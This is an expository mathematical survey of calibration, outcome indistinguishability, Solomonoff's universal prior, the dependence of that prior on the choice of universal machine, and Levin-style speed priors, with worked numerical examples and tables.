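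### Randomized forecasts

The diagonal construction must compute the forecast before it fixes the outcome. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra made this impossible in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) by letting the forecaster choose its probability partly at random. They treated forecasting as a game against an imagined opponent called nature, which may know the program and the whole record but not the current random draw. A forecaster can then be calibrated against every strategy of nature. According to Hart, several journals rejected the paper on the ground that the result could not be true, and it appeared seven years after the technical report.

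Hart's own proof, from 1995, goes as follows:

1. Allow only N forecasts, the midpoints of N equal intervals between 0 and 1. Every probability is then within 1/(2N) of an allowed forecast.
2. Suppose that the forecaster knows nature's strategy, which may itself involve chance. It can compute the probability that the next outcome is 1, given the record, and round it to an allowed forecast. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to K.
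3. The outcomes also fluctuate around their probabilities. This adds at most ½√(N/T) to K on average, which is no more than 1/(2N) once T is at least N³. The expected K is therefore at most 1/N.
4. The game has finitely many strategies, so John von Neumann's minimax theorem applies. If the forecaster has a reply that keeps the expected K to 1/N against each known strategy, then it has one randomized strategy that keeps it to 1/N against all of them.

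Step 4 is the surprising one. In matching pennies, a player who knows the other's choice can always win, but a player who doesn't know it has no safe fixed choice. The forecaster must randomize for the same reason. The bound requires 1,000 statements for an expected error of 10% and a million for 1%.

The proof shows only that a good strategy exists. Searching for it directly is infeasible because, with eleven allowed forecasts and ten statements, Foster and Vohra's version of the game gives the forecaster 11¹⁰²³ deterministic strategies, a number with 1,066 digits. Practical methods instead keep a running account of the errors. Suppose that the statements given 40% include 6 more true ones than forecast, and that those given 50% include 3 fewer. The squares of these gaps total 45. If the forecaster now outputs 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, the expected total rises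 by about 0.69 if the statement is true and 0.62 if it is false. Outputting 40% with certainty would raise the total by 7.56 if the statement is true, so randomizing removes most of the worst-case increase.

Because the output is drawn at random, it no longer expresses a degree of belief. The forecaster has the same knowledge whether the draw produces 40% or 50%, and a second run may give the same statement a different number. A fine grid keeps the two numbers close, so the practical harm may be small. The random draws must also be independent of the list. Mathematical facts meet this condition easily, since they do not depend on coin tosses. But a program that takes its "random" numbers from a generator with a fixed starting value is deterministic, so the diagonal construction makes it fail.

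A good calibration record is also no longer evidence of knowledge. Foster and Vohra point out that calibration cannot distinguish a meteorologist from someone who knows nothing about the weather but randomizes well. They report a more general theorem by Alvaro Sandroni. Suppose a test ends after finitely many outcomes, and a forecaster who knows the true probabilities passes it with probability 1 − ε. Then an ignorant forecaster can also pass it with probability 1 − ε.

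Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra went further and constructed forecasts that are calibrated under any countable collection of checking rules, including the collection of all computable rules. No program can carry out their scheme for that collection. Such a program would have to learn the truth values on any list where they are computable. Averaging its forecasts over its coin tosses would then give a deterministic program that learns every computable pattern, which Putnam's argument rules out.

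### What calibration costs in computation

Forecasters can also avoid the diagonal argument by weakening the definition. Weak calibration replaces the sharp classes in K with overlapping ones, so that forecasts of 0.499 and 0.501 are treated almost the same. Deterministic programs can achieve it, but Hazan and Kakade (2012), in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard*, found an obstacle when the number of possible outcomes, d, is large. They considered two players who each choose a nearly best reply to a forecast of what the other will do. If the forecasts are calibrated, they come to match the players' actual replies, and the players are then close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing strategy. A program that reached small calibration error in total time polynomial in d and in the required precision would therefore find approximate equilibria quickly, which most complexity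 theorists think impossible. The obstacle comes from growing d, so it doesn't affect true-or-false statements, for which d is 2.

For two outcomes, researchers ask how slowly the total error T × K can grow. Hart's bound limits it to about T^(2/3), a rate that Foster and Vohra reached in 1998 and nobody improved on for over two decades. In *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration*, Dagan and colleagues (2024) lowered the exponent by an unspecified amount and proved that it cannot fall below 0.54389. They recast forecasting as a board game in which one player points at empty cells and the other fills them with plus and minus signs, erasing some earlier signs. The calibration error is smaller when the second player can leave fewer signs on the board.

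Their upper bound relied on the minimax theorem and gave no efficient program. In July, *Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gave one with a running time of order T^(7/2) log T. This is polynomial but impractical, since a million statements would take roughly 2 × 10²² steps. In October, *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gave the first explicit exponent below 2/3, about 0.66294, again without an efficient program. For smooth calibration, which also treats nearby forecasts alike, *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) proved in November that the known rate of √T is the best possible. The table ignores constant factors.

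| Bound on total error | Growth | At a million statements |
|---|---|---|
| Classical upper bound | T^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Dai and Fishelson's upper bound | T^0.66294 | about 9,500 |
| Dagan and colleagues' lower bound | T^0.54389 | about 1,800 |
| Smooth calibration, upper and lower bound | √T | 1,000 |

Measuring miscalibration can also be hard. The distance from calibration is the smallest change that would make a set of forecasts perfectly calibrated. *Computational and Statistical Hardness of Calibration Distance* (Qiao, 2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm that computes this distance exactly when all items have equal weight and each has a definite label. A finite list of equally weighted, settled mathematical statements meets both conditions. If either condition fails, computing the distance exactly is NP-hard, though a polynomial-time algorithm can still approximate it.

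### Forecasts that limited tests cannot tell from the truth

Multicalibration requires calibration within every group in a chosen collection. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) traces the idea to work on algorithmic fairness by Hébert-Johnson, Kim, Reingold and Rothblum in 2018, where the groups were parts of a population. For mathematics they could be sets of statements that a fast program recognizes. Dwork and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, generalized the requirement. In the notation of *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022), slightly simplified, choose a collection A of tests and a tolerance ε. Draw a statement x at random, let y be its truth value, and let ỹ be the result of a coin toss that gives 1 with probability p(x). The forecasts p are outcome indistinguishable if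 every test a in A satisfies

|E[a(x, y, p(x))] − E[a(x, ỹ, p(x))]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over the random draws and a outputs a number from 0 to 1. Each test sees a statement, a label and the forecast, and must not react much differently when a coin toss supplies the label. If the tests can see the forecast, the requirement corresponds closely to multicalibration. If they cannot, it corresponds to multiaccuracy, which asks only that the average forecast be right within each group.

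The constant forecast of 30% for the twenty powers of 3 fails a simple test of this kind, which outputs 1 when the label is "true" and the statement two places earlier on the list is also true. With the real labels, the test outputs 1 for 5 of the 20 statements, or 25%. With random labels that have a 30% chance of being "true", the average is 7.5%, so the forecast fails for any ε below 0.175. A test with enough time to compute 3ⁿ can check whether each label is correct. It accepts all the real labels but, on average, only 58% of the random ones. When ε is small, only forecasts close to 0 or 1 can pass this test. The amount of uncertainty the forecasts may express therefore depends on how long the tests are allowed to run.

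Calibrating many groups at once may leave more error than calibrating only the list as a whole. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) notes that by January 2026 no method for groups had achieved an error that grows more slowly than T^(2/3), although Dagan and colleagues had already done so for the whole list.

For a single decision, a few tests may be enough. Suppose a mathematician works on a conjecture only if its forecast probability is above 20%. Two tests matter for this decision. The average forecast must match the fraction of statements that are true, first among those forecast above 20% and then among the rest. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (2025) proves that once forecasts pass the tests tied to a decision, acting on them at face value is minimax, meaning that no other way of using them does better in the worst case over all the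 frequencies the tests leave possible.

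## Mixing all predictors: the universal prior and the choice of machine

The constant forecast of 30% for the powers of 3 is perfectly calibrated, but a forecaster that separates the true statements from the false ones does far better. A mixture combines forecasters so that it never does much worse than the best of them. It starts by giving each forecaster i a weight w(i), and it forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities. After each outcome, it multiplies each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to the outcome, then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

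Suppose a mixture gives the constant, cautious and exact forecasters from the previous section a weight of 1/3 each. Its first forecast is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/3, or about 0.13. The first statement is false, so the weights change to 0.27, 0.35 and 0.38. The table shows the results after all twenty statements.

| Forecaster | Total logarithmic loss | Final weight |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 17.63 bits | 0.000004 |
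| Cautious | 3.04 bits | 0.108 |
| Exact | 0 bits | 0.892 |
| Mixture | 1.42 bits | |

The mixture's regret against the exact forecaster is 1.42 bits, and it could not have exceeded log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. To see why, let pᵢ(x) be the probability that forecaster i gives to the whole record x, the product of its probabilities for the single outcomes. The forecaster's total loss is −log₂ pᵢ(x). With N forecasters and equal weights, the mixture gives x the average of these probabilities, which is at least pᵢ(x)/N for every i. Its loss is therefore at most log₂ N bits more than that of any forecaster in the pool. With 1,024 forecasters, the total regret is at most 10 bits, however long the record.

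No other weighting has a better worst case if the forecasters exclude one another. Suppose that each is certain of a different list of truth values. Any predictor must divide a total probability of at most 1 among these N lists, so some list gets at most 1/N. On that list the predictor loses at least log₂ N bits and the forecaster that is certain of it loses nothing. Equal weights are then the minimax choice. (If the forecasters overlap, a predictor can sometimes do better. Two identical forecasters cost nothing to combine.)

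### Infinitely many rivals

If the pool contains infinitely many forecasters, each certain of a different list, no predictor can have a single finite regret bound against all of them. A bound of B bits would require the predictor to give each list a probability of at least 2⁻ᴮ, and infinitely many such probabilities add up to more than 1. The worst-case regret is therefore infinite under every weighting, so the minimax rule cannot choose between weightings. Some forecasters also have to get less weight than others.

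Each forecaster can still have a bound of its own. The mixture's probability for x is a sum that includes the term w(i) × pᵢ(x) and has no negative terms, so it is at least that large. Taking logarithms gives

regret against forecaster i ≤ log₂(1/w(i)).

Sterkenburg emphasizes that this bound holds for every finite record. It requires no assumption about a random source, so it suits mathematical statements. With the weights 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, the mixture loses at most 1 bit more than the first forecaster and at most about 40 bits more than the millionth.

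We can use description length to set the weights. In a code where no program is the beginning of another, repeated tosses of a fair coin spell out program X with probability 2^(−K(X)). At most one program can come up, so these probabilities add up to at most 1 and can serve as weights. The bound on regret becomes K(X) bits, so each extra bit of program raises the bound by one bit.

Conversely, any prior corresponds to a code that gives short descriptions to whatever has high prior probability, as Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) point out in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. A preference for simple forecasters therefore has no definite meaning until someone chooses a code.

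### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff proposed a mixture of all programs in 1964, and Leonid Levin made the mathematics rigorous a few years later. Take a universal machine U that reads input and writes output one bit at a time and cannot erase what it has written. Feed it coin tosses forever. Solomonoff's prior M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|).

Here |p| is the length of p in bits. The sum covers each input p that makes the output begin with x, unless a shorter beginning of p already does.

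Young (2026), in *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short derivation of the prior's main property. Suppose that U behaves exactly like another machine V after reading a certain string of c bits. The tosses begin with that string with probability 2⁻ᶜ, so M(x) is at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that V gives to x. A forecaster X becomes such a machine if it uses the remaining tosses to draw outcomes from its own forecasts. Hence

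M(x) ≥ 2^(−K(X)) × P_X(x) for every record x,

where P_X(x) is the probability that X gives to x. This is the dominance inequality, and it limits M's regret against X to K(X) bits.

Suppose that a 100-bit program computes every truth value on an infinite list. The program has zero loss, so M's total loss over the whole list is at most 100 bits. Each forecast that gives the correct value a probability below 1 counts toward that limit.

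| Probability given to the correct answer | Minimum loss each time | Maximum number of times |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 or less | 1 bit | 100 |
| 0.9 or less | 0.152 bits | 657 |
| 0.99 or less | 0.0145 bits | 6,896 |

If the 100-bit program is instead the constant 30% forecaster, and 30% of a million statements are true, the program loses about 881,000 bits and M loses at most 100 bits more. The guarantee is weak on short lists, because always answering 0.5 loses exactly 100 bits on the first 100 statements, the same as the extra loss the guarantee allows M.

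The bound doesn't depend on running time, so M comes close to logical omniscience about some mathematical statements. For example, a short program can compute whether the first digit of 3↑ⁿ3 is 1 for each n in turn, although it would take far too long to run in practice. M's total loss on that list is at most the length of the program, so its forecasts must approach 0 and 1 rather than stay near 30%.

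M even does well on statements that the axioms do not settle. One example is the list of statements "program number k eventually stops", for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on. No program can compute all their truth values, and any sound axioms that a program can print leave infinitely many of them undecided. But a short program can compute the first n truth values if it contains n and the number of programs among the first n that stop. It runs those n programs in parallel until that many have stopped, and the rest never stop. Writing down the two numbers takes roughly 2 log₂ n bits, so M's loss on the first n statements grows only about as fast as log n.

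### Approximation from below

M is not computable, but a program can approximate M(x) from below by running all inputs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) whenever it finds an input p whose output begins with x. The total approaches M(x), but we can't tell how far below it the total is, because an input that has produced nothing so far may still produce x.

No program can supply upper estimates that fall towards M(x). If one could, the upper and lower estimates together would determine M(x) to any accuracy, so M's forecasts would be computable. The diagonal argument would then turn those forecasts into a computable list on which M loses at least one bit per statement, contradicting the finite bound on M's total loss for such lists.

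The same argument rules out a computable mixture of all forecasters that always answer, a mixture that Solomonoff also considered. Levin's framework allows programs that may stop producing output, which have the advantage that a program can list them all. The disadvantage is that M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x), because some inputs produce x and then nothing more.

M's forecasts are even harder to approximate than M itself. The forecast that the next statement is true is M(x1)/M(x), and a ratio of two rising estimates can move either way. Sterkenburg proves that no program can approximate these forecasts from below:

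1. Suppose that a program could. Start a list with 1s and keep adding them until the lower estimate for another 1 exceeds 1/2. This must happen, because M learns the list that consists of 1s forever.
2. Add a 0 instead, which costs M more than one bit.
3. Return to adding 1s until the estimate exceeds 1/2 again, add another 0, and continue in this way.

The resulting list is computable, but M's loss on it grows without limit, which contradicts the bound. M's forecasts are only limit-computable, like Demski's prior. Admitting every limit-computable forecaster to the pool doesn't help, because a stronger version of the diagonal argument then shows that the mixture is not limit-computable.

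Even a crude approximation takes a lot of computation. In one scheme that Ebtekar and colleagues describe, each n-bit program beginning gets a fraction 2⁻ⁿ of the computing time. A 100-bit program then advances one step for every 1.3 × 10³⁰ steps computed in total, which takes about 40,000 years at 10¹⁸ steps per second. For an accurate approximation, we must wait for the slowest programs. Among simple machines with five internal states, the slowest one that stops takes 47,176,870 steps. With six states, one known machine stops only after more than 2↑↑↑5 steps.

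### The invariance theorem

M depends on the machine U. Suppose that U needs c bits to emulate V. Any program for V then runs on U with c extra bits at the front, so

K_U(X) ≤ K_V(X) + c and M_U(x) ≥ 2⁻ᶜ × M_V(x).

The same holds in the other direction with another constant. This is the invariance theorem. Markus Müller's *Law without law* (2017) describes how the theory uses such inequalities to justify fixing an arbitrary universal machine and defining everything in terms of it.

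For any two fixed machines, the difference between their losses per statement shrinks towards zero as the list grows. Sterkenburg notes, however, that for a fixed list one can choose two machines to give any ratio between their probabilities for that list. Even a small constant allows large differences between the probabilities that two machines give a single statement. With a constant of 10 bits in each direction, one machine could give a statement a probability of 0.5 and the other 0.0005.

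If a computable random source produces the outcomes, M's forecasts approach the true probabilities with probability 1, whatever the machine. But the theorem does not guarantee that they converge on every list. Marcus Hutter and Andrej Muchnik found that some universal predictors fail to converge on certain lists that count as random for a fair coin. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends this result to other computable sources that satisfy a boundedness condition.

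### Unfavorable machines

A badly chosen universal machine can delay learning arbitrarily long. Suppose a machine V runs the rest of its input on U if the first 1,010 bits are all 0, and otherwise prints its whole input unchanged. V is universal because it can run any program for U that is preceded by 1,010 zeros, but its prior puts nearly all its weight on fair coin tosses.

Suppose V's prior forecasts the list of statements "3ⁿ begins with a 1". After t statements, the coin-tossing part of the prior gives the record a probability of about 2⁻ᵗ, and the rest of the prior contributes at most 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰. The probability of the correct answer therefore stays below 0.501 for the first 1,000 statements, even though a short program for U computes the answers.

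Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that the guarantee also depends on the choice of machine. On a computable list, M makes at most as many errors as there are bits in the list's shortest program. If every program for the machine is longer than m bits, there is no guarantee of fewer than m errors.

Their main results concern AIXI, Hutter's idealized agent, which uses a universal prior to choose the actions with the highest expected reward. One of their priors makes all actions look equally good throughout the agent's finite lifetime. Another makes the agent expect no further reward if it departs from a fixed policy. As long as the agent still expects some reward from that policy, it keeps to it and never discovers its mistake, and no invariance theorem can prevent this.

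A forecaster that works through a list learns each truth value whatever it predicted, so a bad choice of machine adds only a finite amount to its total loss. A mathematician who investigates only the conjectures that already look likely is closer to AIXI's position, because they may never see evidence against some of their mistaken low probabilities.

### The search for a natural machine

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to single out the natural machines mathematically. His example of an unnatural machine uses a string s of a million random bits, to which an ordinary machine gives a probability of about 2^(−1,000,000). The unnatural machine prints s if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs the rest of the input on the ordinary machine. It is also universal, but it gives s a probability above 1/2.

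Müller noticed that the unnatural machine needs one bit to emulate the ordinary one, while the reverse takes about a million bits. So he considered a random walk over all universal machines. At each step the current machine reads a random bit, and the walk moves to the machine that this one has become. The walk avoids any bit that would destroy universality. If the walk settled into spending a fixed share of its time at each machine, those shares could serve as weights, and machines that are hard to emulate would get very little weight.

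Müller proved that the walk does not settle. He constructed a series of universal machines in which the i-th, after reading i random bits, turns into the next one unless all i bits are 0. The probability of moving along the series forever is at least

(1 − 1/2)(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/8) … ≈ 0.289.

So the walk may never return to where it started, and in the long run every machine's share is zero. Some restricted sets of machines have stable shares. In Müller's example, every machine in the set resets to a fixed universal machine when a certain word appears in the input, but the shares depend on which word and machine are chosen.

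He also gives a more general reason for the failure, which is that any computable renaming of the output strings turns one acceptable set of machines into another equally acceptable set. He concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on the machine will have this ambiguity. His argument covers attempts nobody has made yet, so it is weaker than the theorem about the random walk, but it seems hard to avoid. Demski's prior depends on notation in much the same way.

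Young proves that the set of weighted mixtures of Solomonoff priors over all universal machines is exactly the set of Solomonoff priors. Averaging over machines therefore still requires a choice, because choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

### No minimax machine

Perhaps one could choose the machine whose worst regret against all other machines is smallest. For a finite set of N machines this works, because an equal mixture of their priors costs at most log₂ N bits. For the set of all universal machines it fails, whichever machine U one proposes:

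1. Pick any length n. The probabilities that M_U gives to the 2ⁿ strings of n bits add up to at most 1, so some string s gets at most 2⁻ⁿ.
2. Build a machine V that prints s if its first input bit is 0 and otherwise runs the rest of the input on U. V is universal and gives s a probability of at least 1/2.
3. On s, the prior of U therefore loses at least n − 1 bits more than the prior of V.

Since n can be arbitrarily large, no single upper bound on the constant in the invariance theorem holds for all machines. Every U therefore has an infinite worst case, so the minimax rule cannot rank the machines. The same problem arose with the infinite pool of forecasters, with single lists in place of machines.

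Limiting the length of the machines' descriptions makes the answer finite again. Fewer than 2^(L+1) machines have descriptions of at most L bits in an agreed language, so an equal mixture of their priors has a log loss less than L + 1 bits above that of any one of them. No program can determine in every case which of these machines are universal, but the bound still holds when the others are included. This replaces the choice of machine with a choice of language and L.

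### Convergence or computability

Critics of Solomonoff's prior object that it depends on the choice of machine and that no program can compute it. The standard replies are that different priors converge as data accumulate and that programs can approximate the prior. Sven Neth argued in 2023 that defenders cannot give both replies together, because computable approximations need not converge on one another.

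The diagonal argument shows how two approximations can disagree forever. Let A be a computable approximation that gives a probability for every next outcome, and let D be the computable list on which A never gives the correct outcome a probability above 1/2. Another approximation B, based on a different machine, may include a program for D. If it does, B's probability for each correct outcome gets close to 1 as the list grows, while A's stays at 1/2 or below, so the gap between them remains almost 1/2 or more. We could admit only approximations that agree in the long run, but then there would be computable lists that none of them could learn to predict. A universal prior was supposed to make it unnecessary to rule out such lists in advance.

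Sterkenburg, who cites Neth's dilemma, thinks the advice to approximate M has almost no content. For any computable method, one can design a universal machine and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation. Every computable approximation also loses the ability to learn all computable patterns, which was the reason for wanting M. He does not think the theory supports a preference for simplicity either, since the proofs of M's success need only dominance. In his view, the only advice left is to include as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks whether that required so much mathematics. He would rather have researchers examine the assumptions built into the methods they use.

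These objections are convincing against the claim that M provides a universal standard for computable methods. They do not affect the bound of log₂(1/w(i)), which holds for a small, computable pool and lists of any length. A reasoner with limited time can have that guarantee, but must decide which forecasters to include in the pool and how to weight them.

### A reply based on available information

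Solomonoff maintained in 1997 that his prior could serve as a "gold standard" even though no program can compute it. Ebtekar and colleagues defend a version of this view without claiming that simplicity has an absolute meaning. They give the universal machine access to a store q that holds all the information the reasoner already has, such as a snapshot of the World Wide Web. A forecaster then counts as simple if a short program can find or build it from q. Someone who prefers another programming language loses little, because q can contain an interpreter for it.

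Write M^q for the resulting prior. The main theorem says that, up to a constant that depends only on the underlying machine,

regret of M^q against program p on data x ≤ log₂(M^(p,q)(x) / M^q(x)),

where M^(p,q) is the prior with access to both p and q. The right-hand side measures how much better one could predict x if one also had the text of p. This can be far less than the length of p. A program that carries an endless supply of random bits unrelated to the data has an infinite description but may contain little information about x. A second theorem says that a short procedure working from q is very unlikely to produce a program with much additional information about x, even if it uses random numbers.

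This is a good answer to Müller's unnatural machine. The machine's advantage on s is about a million bits because its design contains all million bits of s, and nobody without access to s could have built it except by extraordinary luck. The regret has no upper limit over all machines, but the large values come from rivals that already contain the answers. The drawback is that two people with different stores q may give different probabilities to the same statement. The constants also remain, although Ebtekar and colleagues argue that a suitable underlying machine keeps them small.

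The theorem depends on logarithmic loss, as Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge. If a predictor must instead answer "true" or "false" and the loss is the number of mistakes, there is a list of statements on which M^q gets every answer wrong. Either "always true" or "always false" is right on at least half of that list, so over a million statements M^q makes at least 500,000 more mistakes than one of these two trivial predictors. No program can compute this list, and they doubt that such a list would arise naturally.

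For mathematics, the more serious gap in their analysis is that it leaves out computing time. Suppose a rival has a stored table of the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 for n up to 1,000. By their measure, the table contains very little information about those digits because a short program could compute them all, but the rival's whole advantage is that it does not have to run that program.

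## Charging programs for running time: speed priors

A prior that gives a stored table credit for saving computation has to count running time as well as length. Leonid Levin defined a suitable measure in *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, a 1984 paper that he reissued in 2026. If program p has |p| bits and prints x after t steps, its cost is

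|p| + log₂ t.

Kt(x) is the smallest sum of program length in bits and the base-2 logarithm of running time, over all programs that print x. Adding one bit to the length increases this sum as much as doubling the running time. Levin used natural logarithms, which only changes the units.

A table of the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3 for n up to 1,000 takes about 3,000 bits. Printing it takes a few thousand steps, which adds only about 12 to the penalty. The short program that computes the digits by repeated multiplication has a vastly larger penalty, because even the logarithm of its running time is too large to write out.

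Kt is computable. If the length of a program for x in bits plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time is at most k, the program has at most k bits and prints x within 2ᵏ steps, so we can find Kt(x) by trying every program up to these limits. The length of the shortest program for x, with no limit on running time, is not computable.

### Running all programs in order of cost

Levin used this measure for search problems, such as finding a proof of a given theorem, where a fast program can check a proposed solution but finding one may be hard. Levin (2022), in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, recalls that Andrei Kolmogorov thought Levin's optimal search too abstract but agreed that Levin could include it in a paper he submitted in 1972.

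Jürgen Schmidhuber describes a version called FAST in *Algorithmic Theories of Everything*. In phase i, FAST runs every program p of at most i bits for 2^(i − |p|) steps. In phase 5, for example, a 1-bit program gets 16 steps and a 5-bit program gets one. A program p that needs t steps to print x therefore prints it in phase i exactly when |p| + log₂ t is at most i.

There are 2ˡ possible programs of l bits, and each gets 2^(i − l) steps in phase i, so the programs of each length take 2ⁱ steps altogether. Phase i takes i × 2ⁱ steps, and the first k phases take 2^(k+1) × (k − 1) + 2. Each phase repeats all the work of the previous one, but this matters little because each phase takes more than twice as long as the one before.

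Levin's search is at most a constant factor slower than the fastest possible algorithm for any search problem. If the best algorithm is a program of l bits that takes t steps, the search takes about 2ˡ × t steps. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) uses the same formula. The factor 2ˡ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, but for a 100-bit program it is about 10³⁰.

The choice of universal machine therefore directly affects search time, since every unnecessary bit it adds to a program doubles that time. Levin suspects that human brains contain a machine that adds very few such bits, because people largely agree on what is neat and what is cumbersome, but he calls this just a feeling. Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, asked whether the exponential dependence on program length in several of Levin's results could become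 polynomial. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* instead proposes using experience to speed up the search. If past data make the solution's description 20 bits shorter, the search becomes about a million times faster.

This measure also applies to single statements. We can use it to ask how hard it is to find a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whereas complexity theorists usually study how hard it is to prove theorems in general. Levin points out that the shortest proof may not be the easiest to find, since a longer proof may score lower on this measure.

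### Two speed priors

Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, turned the phases into a prior. He started from the postulate that the total probability of everything that takes more than t steps to compute should be inversely proportional to t. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before, so he gave it half the weight:

S_Fast(x) = Σ 2⁻ⁱ × (the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that print x in phase i),

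where the outer sum runs over all phases i. As with Solomonoff's prior M, a program counts as printing x if its output begins with x.

One can also sample from S_Fast by tossing a coin. If the first heads comes on toss i, the universal machine starts with a limit of 2ⁱ steps. Whenever it needs an input bit, another toss chooses the bit and the limit is halved. For a program of l bits and t steps to finish, the input tosses must match the program's bits, which has probability 2⁻ˡ. The initial limit must also be at least 2ˡ × t, because reading l bits halves it l times, and the probability of this is about 2⁻ˡ/t. The product of the two probabilities is about 2⁻²ˡ/t, so S_Fast counts the program's length twice.

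Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, proposed a variant that counts it once:

S_Kt(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|)/t(p, x),

where the sum covers every program p that prints x, and t(p, x) is the time p takes to do so. Each program's weight is simply 2 to the power of minus its cost.

To compare the two exactly, suppose that a program of l bits and t steps first prints x in phase i. It prints x again in every later phase, so its total contribution to S_Fast is

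2⁻ˡ × (2⁻ⁱ + 2⁻ⁱ⁻¹ + 2⁻ⁱ⁻² + …) = 2 × 2⁻ˡ × 2⁻ⁱ.

Since i is l + log₂ t rounded up to a whole number, 2⁻ⁱ lies between half of 2⁻ˡ/t and its full value. The program therefore contributes between one and two times 2⁻²ˡ/t, while its weight in S_Kt is 2⁻ˡ/t.

### Two programs under three priors

Suppose two programs both print the record of truth values so far but disagree about the next statement. Program A is 20 bits long and takes 2³⁰ steps, about a billion. Program B is 35 bits long and takes 2¹⁰ steps, about a thousand.

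| Prior | Weight of a program | Program A | Program B | Favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solomonoff's prior | 2⁻ˡ | 2⁻²⁰ | 2⁻³⁵ | A by 2¹⁵ = 32,768 |
| S_Kt | 2⁻ˡ/t | 2⁻⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁴⁵ | B by 2⁵ = 32 |
| S_Fast | 2⁻²ˡ/t | 2⁻⁷⁰ | 2⁻⁸⁰ | A by 2¹⁰ = 1,024 |

Program B is 15 bits longer than program A but runs 2²⁰ times faster. Solomonoff's prior doesn't depend on speed, so it gives A more weight. Under S_Kt, a program must be twice as fast to make up for each extra bit. B therefore needs to be 2¹⁵ times faster to match A, and since it is faster than that, it gets more weight. Under S_Fast, a program must be four times as fast for each extra bit, so B would need to be 2³⁰ times faster and falls short by a factor of 2¹⁰.

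If no other programs mattered, S_Kt would give B's forecast about 97% of the weight, and S_Fast would give A's forecast 99.9%. Yet the FAST search itself finds B first, in phase 45, after at most 3 × 10¹⁵ steps. It finds A in phase 50, after more than ten times as many steps. S_Fast ranks A above B because it discounts programs for length again within each phase.

Neither prior's way of weighing program length against running time is obviously right. The choice between them has to be based on how well each one predicts and how long it takes to compute.

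### Slow programs lose their influence

Filan and colleagues show that S_Kt shares two properties of S_Fast that justify the name "speed prior". First, strings that no program can print within t steps have a total probability of at most 1/t, which is a slightly weaker form of Schmidhuber's postulate. Second, if some program prints the first n truth values in a long list within f(n) steps, and g grows faster than f, then programs that take more than g(n) steps contribute a share of the prior that approaches zero as n grows.

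This follows because the slow programs' weights add up to at most 1/g(n), while a single fast program of l bits has weight at least 2⁻ˡ/f(n). The ratio of the slow programs' total weight to the fast program's weight is therefore at most 2ˡ × f(n)/g(n), which tends to 0. But this bound can shrink slowly. If the fast program has 20 bits and takes n² steps, and the slow programs take n³, the bound is 2²⁰/n, which falls to 1% only after about 100 million statements. For a 100-bit program, it takes about 10³² statements.

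Someone who believes in a speed prior therefore expects the patterns in a long record to come from fast programs. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress* (2026) finds that, if the speed prior generated the data, further computation has almost no chance of finding a shorter explanation. Schmidhuber argued that if a speed prior generated the universe, events that look random, such as the decay of a neutron, must follow from a short, fast program that nobody has found yet. He acknowledged that this goes against mainstream physics.

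### What the speed priors can predict

Both priors have a guarantee like M's on a list that a fast program computes. Suppose a 100-bit program computes the first n truth values in n³ steps. S_Kt gives those values a probability of at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n³, because this program is one term in the sum, so the total logarithmic loss of S_Kt is at most 100 + 3 log₂ n bits. For S_Fast the limit is 200 + 3 log₂ n bits. A predictor that always picks the more probable answer loses at least one bit with each mistake, so these limits also apply to the number of mistakes.

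| Statements | M | S_Kt | S_Fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 129 | 229 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 159 | 259 |

Filan and colleagues prove this logarithmic growth for every deterministic list that a program can compute in polynomial time. The calculation also works for slower programs. If the running time is 2^√n, S_Kt makes at most 100 + √n mistakes, or 1,100 in the first million predictions. If the running time is 2ⁿ, the limit is 100 + n, which is useless because it exceeds the number of predictions. So speed priors have no useful guarantee on the first digits of 3↑ⁿ3, while M eventually approaches certainty on them.

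For sequences that involve chance, the bound for S_Kt requires the source to be estimable in polynomial time. This means that a polynomial-time program can compute the probability μ(x) of any record x to within a constant factor. Let the loss for each prediction lie between 0 and 1, and let L be the expected total loss of a predictor that knows μ. A predictor that minimizes expected loss according to S_Kt then has an expected total loss of at most

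L + 2D + 2√(L × D),

where D grows no faster than log n. Since L is at most n, the extra loss is at most of the order of √(n log n). It shrinks to the order of log n when the informed predictor makes no mistakes.

The proof has to show that S_Kt gives each record nearly as much probability as μ does:

1. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into one interval for each possible record of n truth values, with widths equal to the estimated probabilities. A decoding program treats its input bits as the digits of a binary fraction. It reads bits until only one interval could contain the number, and then prints that record.
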